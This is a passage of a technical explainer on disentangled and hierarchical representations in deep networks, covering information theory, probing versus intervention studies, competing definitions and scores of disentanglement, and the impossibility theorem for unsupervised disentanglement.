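# Disentangled and Hierarchical Representations in Deep Networks, and What Information Theory Says About Them

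## What do "representation", "information" and "hierarchy" mean in a deep network?

A deep network is a function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers that transform an input step by step. The layers between the input and the output produce lists of intermediate numbers, and researchers have long made three claims about these lists: that they separate the factors behind the data, such as an object's colour and its position; that they represent complex features built from simple ones; and that they keep the information a task needs while losing the rest. The claims often appear together, but a person could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

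Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, used the term "factors of variation" for aspects of the data that can vary separately and often independently, such as the position, orientation and lighting of an object in a photograph. He described deep learning as a search for feature hierarchies, with edges combining into local shapes and shapes into object parts, and suggested, with an explicit "maybe", that each stage disentangles the factors better than the one before. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, hypothesised that the success of a learning algorithm depends largely on how much its representation entangles and hides those factors. They also noted that a feature invariant to lighting discards information about the lighting, whereas a disentangled representation keeps that information separate from the other factors. Since the factors that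 will matter usually aren't known in advance, they recommended disentangling as many as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. This advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that good networks keep only what their task needs. They wrote that how to turn it into a training objective was an open question.

### One input in a small network

Suppose a network detects edges in a picture of two pixels, with brightness 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Its first layer has two units. One subtracts the right pixel from the left and gets 0.7. The other subtracts the left pixel from the right and gets −0.7. Both units then replace any negative number with zero, so the layer's output is (0.7, 0). The second layer adds these two numbers and returns 0.7. If the pixels swap places, the first layer's output is (0, 0.7) and the second layer still returns 0.7.

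The multipliers are the weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. The numbers (0.7, 0) are activations, which change with each input. The vector of activations at a layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses a wider definition that covers any function of the input, including one with random noise. In the edge detector, the first layer's representation still holds the direction of the edge, but the output has lost it. Both have lost the overall brightness, since pixels of 0.8 and 0.1 would produce the same numbers.

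### One token in a transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nearly all use the transformer architecture. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token.

Consider the last token of "The capital of France is". The model looks up that token's row in an embedding matrix, and this row is the starting vector. Each layer then does two things to it. First come the attention heads. Each head computes how much weight to give to the current position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current vector. Next, a feedforward block, which is a small network not unlike the edge detector, processes the vector at each position separately and adds its own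 output. The running total is the residual stream. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, the vector after the last of $L$ layers is

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}\right),$$

where $x^0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks. A final matrix, the unembedding, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of that vector with $x^L$ is the token's score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. Because the unembedding is linear, the logit for "Paris" splits into a separate contribution from each component, provided one treats the rescaling that transformers apply to their vectors as fixed.

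The choice of coordinates matters when people ask whether a model stores things separately. Ferrando and colleagues point out that in a purely linear network, one can rotate the hidden vectors and undo the rotation in the next weight matrix without changing the output, so no single coordinate has a special status. Replacing each negative coordinate with zero removes this freedom and makes individual neurons inside a feedforward block more likely to be meaningful on their own. The blocks read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, so researchers mostly look for meaningful directions in the stream rather than meaningful coordinates.

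### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $x$ it is $H(x) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(x)]$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47, since its result is seldom a surprise. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.)

The mutual information $I(a;b) = H(a) - H(a|b)$ is the amount by which knowing one variable, $b$, reduces uncertainty about another, $a$. Suppose someone rolls a fair eight-sided die and reveals only whether the number is odd. Four of the eight faces remain possible, so the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, and the mutual information between the roll and what was revealed is 1 bit.

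The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, $p$ and $q$. It is the average of $\log_2 (p/q)$ over outcomes drawn from $p$. If $p$ is a fair coin and $q$ is a forecast that gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives about 0.19 bits, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

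Total correlation applies this to the components of a vector $z$. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if each kept its own frequencies but all were independent, which works out as

$$TC(z) = \sum_i H(z_i) - H(z).$$

Two fair coins that always agree have 1 bit of entropy each and 1 bit as a pair, so their total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Total correlation also detects dependence that is absent from every pair of variables. If you toss two fair coins and place a third heads up when they match and tails up when they don't, any two of the coins are independent, but the total correlation of all three is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Achille and Soatto call a representation disentangled when its total correlation is zero, which is one of several definitions of the term.

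Processing cannot create information. If $c$ depends on $a$ only through $b$, the data processing inequality gives $I(a;c) \le I(a;b)$. If someone records only that the die showed an odd number, no later calculation can recover the other 2 bits. Similarly, a classifier's last layer cannot contain more information about whether a photograph shows a dog than the pixels do. When people say that later layers represent dogs "better", they must mean that the information is easier to extract from those layers.

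Applying the inequality layer by layer requires each layer to depend on the input only through the layer before. Achille and Soatto note that skip connections, which carry an earlier output around later layers, can break this condition between single layers, although it still holds between whole blocks. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the vectors at all token positions taken together, which cannot gain information about the prompt from layer to layer. The vector at a single position can, because attention brings in information from other positions.

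### What the activations hold and what the weights hold

"The information in a network" can mean either $I(z;x)$, the information that the activations $z$ carry about the current input $x$, or $I(w;\mathcal{D})$, the information that the weights $w$ carry about the training dataset $\mathcal{D}$. To define $I(w;\mathcal{D})$, Achille and Soatto treat the trained weights as a random variable whose value depends on the data, the initial weights and the order of training steps.

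The amount of information in a network's weights can differ greatly from the amount in its activations. Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs by tossing a coin for each, then trains a network until it reproduces every label. Anyone with the photographs and the weights can recover all the tosses, so the weights hold at least 1,000 bits about the training labels. Yet the network's yes-or-no answer to a new photograph carries at most 1 bit about that photograph. Conversely, the weights of an untrained, random network hold no information about any dataset, but its activations may still preserve the input completely. The literature on the information bottleneck (a trade-off between keeping and discarding information) focuses on how activations lose information, but measurements of this loss alone are not enough to determine how much a network has memorised.

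### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

"Hierarchy" sometimes means that later layers take the results of earlier layers as their input. Every deep network has this property, even an untrained one. Bengio defines depth as the number of levels of non-linear operations that the function composes. In a transformer, the number of layers can overstate how much composition takes place. Ferrando and colleagues expand a simplified model with two attention layers of one head each into four routes from input to output. One runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding, two pass through a single head, and only one passes through both.

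"Hierarchical" can also describe the data. A photograph may contain a face, the face contains an eye, and the eye contains edges; sentences contain phrases, which contain words. This part–whole structure exists whether or not a network uses it, and it takes experiments to find out if a given network does. A deep network can also be trained on data without this structure, such as a table of random numbers.

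Hierarchy can also mean taxonomy, in which "is a kind of" relations connect concepts: a dog is a kind of mammal, and a mammal is a kind of animal. This differs from the relation of part to whole, since a wheel is part of a car but not a kind of car. The early literature tended to conflate taxonomy with the other meanings. Bengio and colleagues listed as a general assumption about the world that abstract concepts can be defined in terms of less abstract ones, tied this assumption to deep networks, and counted a category as more abstract when it covers more varied phenomena. This view has some merit, because the category of men, in Bengio's example, includes images that differ greatly pixel by pixel, and a detector for it would plausibly need many intermediate features. But finding edge detectors in early layers and face detectors in late ones doesn't show whether a model's vector for "dog"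 bears any regular relation to its vector for "animal".

### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually find out what a representation contains by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property from the activations while the network stays fixed. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a well-known case in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to decode which pieces were on which squares.

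Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the representation and the property. Pimentel and colleagues have argued that the most powerful probe therefore gives the best estimate. But a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang tested for this by giving words random labels, which a probe can predict only by memorising them. Non-linear probes tended to do well on the random labels too, while linear probes did much worse. This is a reason to prefer simple probes, though they measure how easily a property can be extracted and may miss information present in a more complicated form.

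Successful decoding does not show whether the network uses what the probe found. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such information can be left over from earlier processing and not used in later computation.

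An intervention directly tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The experimenter changes an activation, lets the rest of the computation run, and looks at the output. Early results disagreed. In Belinkov's account, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, which improved the model's performance on sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's representations, and found that removing a property did not necessarily do much damage, even when probes could read it with high accuracy.

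*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives a mechanism for one kind of failure. The researchers fitted linear probes for the birth year of 8,000 named people to layer 8 of the language model Llama-2-7B. To test a probe's direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with another person's value, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the second person's. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, leaving about 7 percent of their variance unexplained on its training data. Swapping values along its direction gave a squared error of 13.7, no better than leaving the model unchanged. A probe with a penalty on large weights left 25 percent unexplained, but swapping values along its direction reduced the error to 7.1.

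The explanation lies in a formula for the weight that a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations (the perpendicular axes along which they vary):

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Here $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the activation's coordinate along the direction and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of that coordinate, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, even a chance covariance gives a very large weight to a direction along which activations hardly vary. Such directions help the fit, but swapping values along them barely changes the activation. More data does not necessarily fix this. In a toy transformer for which Emneby and colleagues could enumerate every input sequence up to length eight, the unpenalised probe again decoded best but did about a hundred times worse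 under intervention.

The regularised probe's error of 7.1 is still large, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of about 2.7 decades. A direction optimised for the intervention itself reached only 6.4. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty based on its intervention results, so a researcher who tunes a probe for accuracy in the usual way might not find the same direction.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a finer test in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own sensitivity flipped up to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked high for the probe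 alone flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2 percent against 8.5. All of these results come from one layer of one model under an instruction to deceive.

A network can also use information that a linear probe can read only weakly. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the middle-layer vectors for image patches containing objects influenced the predicted count, although a linear probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, the probe read the count from those patches accurately, but their vectors no longer influenced the answer.

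## What counts as a disentangled representation, and how is it measured?

Suppose a dataset contains pictures of single objects that vary in shape, colour and position. Most researchers would call a representation of the pictures disentangled if it kept these factors apart, but they disagree about what that involves. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) lists disagreements over what counts as a factor, whether a factor should take up one dimension or several, and whether the factors must line up with the coordinate axes. Researchers use at least four kinds of definition, and a representation can satisfy one while failing another.

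### Independent components

Achille and Soatto's definition, zero total correlation, requires only that the components be mutually independent. Testing this doesn't require knowing the factors, but total correlation is difficult to estimate. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate normal distribution to 10,000 representation vectors and computed the total correlation of the fit, which is $-\frac{1}{2}\ln\det R$ for a correlation matrix $R$. For two components with a correlation of 0.8, this is about 0.51 nats. A high value is strong evidence of dependence, but a low one can be misleading because the fit captures only correlations between pairs. It would miss, for example, the dependence among the three coins described earlier.

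The result also depends on which vector researchers measure. Most of this research uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each image as a normal distribution over short vectors and reconstruct the image from a sample. Researchers usually take the mean of that distribution as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that in two common types of VAE, a stronger training penalty made the components of the sampled vector less dependent on each other but made the components of the mean vector more dependent.

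Independent components also need not correspond to the factors. A vector of independent random numbers has zero total correlation but contains no information about the picture. An accurate representation can also fail a test for independence if the factors are statistically dependent. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fruit, whose type and colour are different concepts but statistically dependent. A representation with one component for each would have a positive total correlation.

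### One factor per dimension

A second approach compares the representation with a list of known factors. Carbonneau and colleagues distinguish three properties. A representation is modular if each dimension depends on at most one factor, compact if each factor affects only one dimension, and explicit if one can recover the factors' values from it. Eastwood and Williams call these properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, using "disentanglement" narrowly to mean modularity.

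A representation can be modular without being compact. If it stores an angle $\theta$ as the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, two dimensions encode one factor. Using two dimensions avoids the jump from $2\pi$ back to 0 that a single number for the angle would make after a full turn. A representation can also be compact without being modular. If three shapes are numbered from 0 to 2 and ten colours from 0 to 9, a representation can store each object as the single number 10 × shape + colour. Shape and colour then each affect only one dimension, but they share it. Modularity does imply compactness when a representation includes every factor and has exactly as many dimensions as factors.

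Carbonneau and colleagues consider modularity more important in practice. Lighting in a photograph, for example, has a position, direction, colour and intensity, and few users would mind if it took up several dimensions, as long as no other factor affected those dimensions.

### Transformations that act on separate subspaces

Higgins and colleagues defined disentanglement in terms of transformations instead of factors. Their example is a grid containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour in steps around a colour wheel. An object that leaves one edge of the grid comes back at the opposite edge. The transformations form a group $G$, which means roughly that one can combine and undo them. This group splits into three subgroups, $G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c$, each of which changes only one property of the object (horizontal position, vertical position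 or colour).

Let $f$ be the map from states of the world to representations, by way of pixels. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Each transformation $g$ has a counterpart that acts on representations.
2. Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the representation: $f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$ for every state $w$.
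3. The representation space divides into subspaces, and each subgroup changes only its own.

A stricter, linear version also requires every transformation to act on its subspace by matrix multiplication. For a grid with $N$ positions in each direction and $N$ colours, Higgins and colleagues give a representation with three points, each on its own circle. The horizontal position $x$ becomes the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with $\theta = 2\pi x/N$, and the vertical position and colour are encoded the same way. One step to the right multiplies the first point by a rotation matrix, turning it by $1/N$ of a full circle, and leaves the other two unchanged. A VAE they trained on images of the grid learned approximately $(\lambda_x x, \lambda_y y, \lambda_c c)$, three scaled coordinates. This roughly satisfies the general definition but not the linear one, because a step adds a constant instead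 of multiplying by a matrix. It also loses the wraparound at the edges.

This definition lets a factor span several dimensions and does not require subspaces to follow the coordinate axes. Under it, a representation can disentangle rotation from colour, but it cannot disentangle the three axes of rotation, even though separating them seems natural. Rotating an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order, so the group of three-dimensional rotations does not split into one subgroup per axis.

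The definition's weak point is the choice of split. One can treat position as one factor or two, and some splits mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a "natural" split and leave finding it to future work, suggesting that an agent might discover it by acting on its surroundings. They also distinguish their use of "disentangled" from that in Achille and Soatto's line of work, where disentangling a nuisance mostly means separating it in order to discard it. The definition from Higgins and colleagues keeps the information about every transformation.

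### Changes in one factor at a time

A fourth kind of definition relies on interventions on the data. Locatello and colleagues, following Shu and others, describe two versions. Under consistency, some set of dimensions should stay constant when, for example, an object's shape is fixed and everything else is redrawn. Under restrictiveness, changing only the colour should change only the dimensions for colour. The two are equivalent when the factors are independent and have no common cause. Because these interventions change the input, they test what the encoder does with a factor, but not whether a later layer uses the result.

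### How the main scores work

Most scores measure how well a representation meets either the second or the fourth kind of definition. In the formulas below, $v_1,\dots,v_M$ are the known factors and $z_1,\dots,z_d$ are the dimensions of the representation. The formulas follow Carbonneau and colleagues, with practical details from Locatello and colleagues.

Higgins and others introduced the β-VAE score in 2017 along with the β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger training penalty. One picks a factor at random and draws $L$ pairs of images that agree on that factor, with the other factors free to vary. For each dimension, one averages the absolute difference within the pairs:

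$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|z_j^{(l)} - z_j'^{(l)}\right|.$$

If a dimension encodes only the fixed factor, its average difference will be close to zero. After many repetitions, one trains a linear classifier to predict the fixed factor from the vector $\delta$. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give $1/M$. Locatello and colleagues used 64 pairs for each vector, 10,000 vectors for training and 5,000 for testing.

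The FactorVAE score, from Kim and Mnih, uses batches in which every image has the same value of one factor. It finds the dimension that varies least relative to its usual variance,

$$j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{\text{Var}_{\text{batch}}(z_j)}{\text{Var}_{\text{all}}(z_j)},$$

and each batch casts a vote linking dimension $j^*$ to the fixed factor. A classifier then assigns each dimension to the factor with the most votes, and the score is again the accuracy. Since the classifier sees only one dimension per batch, it cannot identify a factor by combining several, as the linear classifier can.

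The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and others, needs no classifier. For each factor, one computes its mutual information with every dimension, then subtracts the second-highest value from the highest and divides by the factor's entropy:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{I(v_i;z_{*}) - I(v_i;z_{\circ})}{H(v_i)}.$$

Here $z_*$ and $z_\circ$ are the most and second-most informative dimensions for factor $i$. The MIG measures compactness, not modularity. For example, if one dimension of a representation is 10 × shape + colour and the other is pure noise, the first determines both factors and the second carries no information about either, so the MIG is a perfect 1.

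SAP (separated attribute predictability), from Kumar and others, has the same structure but measures how well a linear model predicts each factor from each dimension alone. For continuous factors, the entry $S_{ij}$ is the share of the variance of $v_i$ that a regression on $z_j$ explains, and

$$\text{SAP} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(S_{i*} - S_{i\circ}\right).$$

Eastwood and Williams's DCI is a set of three scores. One trains a model to predict each factor from the whole representation and reads off how important each dimension was, which gives a table of importances $R_{ij}$ for factor $i$ and dimension $j$. For disentanglement, one divides each dimension's importances by their total, so that $p_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{kj}$, and computes

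$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{ij}\log_M p_{ij}.$$

The score $D_j$ is 1 if dimension $j$ matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With two factors and importances of 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.28. The overall score is an average of $D_j$ weighted by how much each dimension matters, so a dimension that predicts nothing hardly counts. Completeness applies the same formula to the spread of one factor over $d$ dimensions, with logarithms to base $d$. Informativeness measures the accuracy of the predictions.

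### Two factors, rotated by 45 degrees

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be independent standard normal factors, and suppose a network represents them as

$$z_1 = \frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{v_2-v_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The covariance of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is half the variance of $v_2$ minus half the variance of $v_1$, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the total correlation is zero and the representation is perfectly disentangled by Achille and Soatto's definition.

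Yet each component depends equally on both factors. The correlation between any component and any factor has size $1/\sqrt{2}$, and for normal variables with correlation $\rho$ the mutual information is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35 \text{ nats},$$

or half a bit. Each factor's highest and second-highest values are the same, so the MIG is zero. The network has lost nothing, since $v_1 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v_2 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, but recovering either factor takes both components.

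The other scores follow from the same symmetry. Each component explains half the variance of each factor, so SAP is zero. A linear model gives both components equal weight, so disentanglement and completeness are zero while informativeness is perfect. When $v_1$ is fixed, the differences in both components equal the difference in $v_2$ divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Fixing $v_2$ produces differences with the same distribution, so a classifier can't identify the fixed factor better than chance.

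| Measure | Factors stored separately | Factors rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Total correlation | 0 | 0 |
| β-VAE score | 1 | 1/2 (guessing) |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 1/2 (guessing) |
| MIG, with values sorted into bins | 1 | 0 |
| SAP | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement and completeness | 1 | 0 |
| DCI informativeness | perfect | perfect |

By contrast, the rotated representation is disentangled under Higgins and colleagues' definition. If the transformations are adding a constant to $v_1$ and adding a constant to $v_2$, the first moves the representation along one diagonal and the second moves it along the other, so each acts on its own subspace. The same would hold for any invertible linear mixture of the factors, even if the two directions were only a few degrees apart.

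Whether a score should penalise rotation is therefore disputed. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that the factors remain independent after a rotation and that a good score would recognise this. Someone who wants to adjust a picture's colour by changing one number would presumably disagree. The example also shows why independence alone cannot identify the factors, a problem that Locatello and colleagues formalised in an impossibility theorem.

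### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models, using six VAE-based methods and eight image datasets, and compared how different scores ranked them. Most of the rankings agreed closely on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, and on two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores were especially close to each other, as were MIG and DCI disentanglement. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score was an exception to the general agreement and, to a lesser extent, so was the interventional robustness score of Suter and others. The interventional robustness score is based on restrictiveness, and it did not correlate strongly with the scores based on consistency, even though the two notions should be equivalent for independent factors.

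Disentanglement metrics that correlate across thousands of models can still give very different comparisons of any two of them. Locatello and colleagues show two models of coloured three-dimensional shapes that look about equally disentangled when one varies each dimension in turn. The first has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 against 0.94). They also used one metric to choose training settings, then checked with a new random seed whether those settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones. On the same dataset, the chosen settings did so in 81.9 percent of trials when evaluated with the same metric, and in 62.1 percent when evaluated with a different one.

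Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs with different settings on each of two datasets, one of cars and one of small toys, and found many pairs of scores whose rankings correlated weakly or even negatively. Trained networks make it hard to tell which score is at fault, since nobody knows the true relation between factors and dimensions, so they also built representations by hand:

- They stored four angles as sines and cosines. Using random forests (collections of decision trees) as the predictor, DCI gave 1.0 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness, which is about right for factors that each occupy two of eight dimensions. The MIG was 0.
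- They stored each factor twice, then four times. Completeness from random forests fell from 0.7 to 0.4, but the MIG was 0 both times, since it compares only the top two dimensions. DCI with a lasso (a linear regression that drives unneeded weights to zero) gave a perfect 1.0 for completeness, because the lasso ignored the duplicates.
- They blended eight factors so that each dimension was an equal mixture of two. The β-VAE score was still perfect. Fixing a factor reduces the differences in two dimensions, and each factor has a different pair, so the classifier can still identify it.
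- They replaced the representation with noise. DCI with a lasso still gave more than 0.3 for disentanglement and for completeness.

*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports a similar disagreement between scores for a rotated representation. The representation got 0.96 on the β-VAE score but only 0.34 on the FactorVAE score, about the same as a random representation. It also got 0.17 on the MIG and 0.40 on DCI disentanglement. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) concludes from a theoretical analysis that existing scores can give low values to representations that meet the definition of disentanglement and high values to ones that don't.

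Carbonneau and colleagues judged DCI with random forests the best overall choice, though it was also by far the slowest to compute. They advised reporting each property and each factor separately. This seems right, because a model that does slightly badly on every factor can have the same average score as one that fails completely on two.

### What later measures repair

Some newer scores each fix one defect in an older score. MIG-sup reverses MIG's comparison by computing, for each dimension, the gap between the two factors it is most informative about. This detects a dimension that encodes 10 × shape + colour, which is fully informative about both factors and so has a gap of zero. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) proposes a bounded variant of SAP that doesn't require training extra regression models. DCI-ES (Eastwood et al., 2023) extends DCI to representations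 with more or fewer dimensions than factors.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested whether the common scores are reliable outside simple conditions. They began by asking which ambiguity a researcher would accept. One researcher might want to recover each factor up to reordering and rescaling, while another might accept any invertible linear mixture of the factors. A score suited to one goal will give misleading results for the other. The rotated representation meets only the second standard.

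They concentrated on DCI disentanglement, $R^2$ and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). $R^2$ is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the whole representation explains. MCC pairs each factor with a different dimension to make the correlations as high as possible, then averages them. Of 62 papers they reviewed on recovering hidden factors, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on $R^2$ and 2 on DCI.

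MCC, DCI and $R^2$ all worked when the factors were independent and the representation had one dimension for each. When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC rose as high as 0.97 for a representation that mixed them all, while DCI disentanglement fell to nearly zero under even modest mixing. MCC also stayed at 1.0 when the representation kept only one factor. Extra dimensions raised the DCI disentanglement score of a mixed representation from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten. $R^2$ was the most reliable with correlated factors and with noise, but it cannot distinguish separate factors from a linear mixture of them.

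Small samples inflate MCC because the pairing step selects the best of many accidental correlations. MCC was 0.83 for pure noise with as many dimensions as factors and half as many dimensions as samples. Joshi and colleagues warn that evaluations of language models often have even fewer samples per dimension. The inflation there would probably be milder, because their approximation for the expected MCC under noise, $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ for $m$ dimensions and $n$ samples, gives about 0.24, up to a constant, for 4,096 dimensions and 300 samples. That is still too much to ignore, but reporting the score of a random representation alongside the real one, as they advise, would deal with most of it. They tested only representations built by formula, with continuous factors, so it is not yet known how often these failures occur in trained networks.

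The older scores remain in use. *GDLAM* (2026), a model that learns robot actions, reports Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, the MIG and DCI.

### Why the scores need known factors

Every measure here except total correlation compares the representation with true factor values. For synthetic images, the generating program supplies these values. *GDLAM* uses seven factors of a robot's recorded motion, six for arm movement and one for the gripper. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores also require many examples that share one factor's value while the others vary.

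Natural text doesn't come with a list of its underlying factors. A researcher could label sentences for tense, topic and sentiment, but the resulting score would apply only to those three. Carbonneau and colleagues found that DCI and the MIG hardly changed when they measured only some of the eight factors in a perfect representation. This is convenient when labels are incomplete, but it also means that these scores cannot reveal whether a dimension for sentiment also encodes sarcasm if nobody has labelled sarcasm.

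It is also unclear how finely to divide the factors. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Two physical laws connect these quantities, so temperature and current determine the other two, and a representation of temperature and current alone loses no information. None of the scores they tested could detect this redundancy when a quantity depended jointly on two others. The laws for a circuit are at least known. Properties of text are also related, as when formal wording accompanies legal topics, which it tends to do, but no one knows which of the many properties a reader might name are redundant.

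Researchers do apply the classical scores to language. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of text autoencoders, lists the β-VAE, FactorVAE and MIG scores among the common metrics. These scores can show whether a model separates factors that someone has already chosen and labelled, but they cannot measure how disentangled a language model is overall. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) also reject the ideal of one dimension per factor for concepts learned from natural data. They instead test whether a whole subspace holds one labelled concept, such as gender, without holding or damaging another, such as profession.

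## Can a network find the underlying factors without being told them?

Computing a disentanglement score requires the true factor values, but training a network to separate the factors might not. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that a network shown only unlabelled pictures is not guaranteed to separate shape, colour and position just because those factors varied independently when the pictures were made. Researchers had hoped that this independence would be enough.

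### The impossibility theorem

Let $z$ consist of $d \geq 2$ independent factors with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. According to the theorem, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ from the space of factors to itself such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and, almost everywhere, $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ for every $i$ and $j$. The derivative condition means that a change in any one factor changes every component of $f(z)$.

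Suppose a program draws pictures from $z$. Someone could rewrite it to take $\hat z = f(z)$ as its input, undo $f$, and draw the same picture. Both programs have independent inputs and produce the same distribution of pictures, so a learner can't distinguish between them from the pictures alone. A representation that disentangles $z$ therefore entangles $\hat z$, and vice versa.

The proof extends the 45-degree rotation from the previous section, which leaves independent normal factors independent. For factors with other distributions, Locatello and colleagues convert to normal variables, rotate, and convert back:

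1. Replace each factor with its percentile, $P(z_i \le v_i)$ for a value $v_i$. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function to each percentile, which gives independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. The variables are still independent and standard normal, but each now depends on all the factors.
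4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Suppose brightness and horizontal position are both uniform between 0 and 1, and a picture has the values (0.9, 0.5). Step 2 gives (1.28, 0), the 45-degree rotation gives (0.91, −0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.18). If only the brightness changes, dropping to 0.5, both new coordinates change, to (0.5, 0.5). Over the whole dataset, the new coordinates are uniform and independent, like the old ones.

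An older result of this kind comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphones. Comon showed in 1994 that the signals can be recovered, up to order and scale, if the mixing is linear and the signals are not normally distributed. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that recovery is impossible in general when the mixing can be non-linear. Steps 1 and 2 above suggest that this is because a non-linear function can turn any independent signals into normal ones, and then nothing rules out a rotation. Locatello and colleagues say the main novelty of their theorem is an explicit construction in which every component depends on every factor.

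The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and real data may be easier to disentangle. A representation that mixes the factors through percentiles and rotations might be harder for a network to learn than the original factors, in which case the network would tend to learn the originals. Locatello and colleagues accept that such preferences, called inductive biases, could make unsupervised disentanglement work in practice. But the biases have to suit the dataset, and the pictures alone aren't enough to confirm that they do.

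### An experiment with 12,000 models

They also tested the methods that people were using at the time, all of them variants of the VAE. For each image $x$, a β-VAE maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

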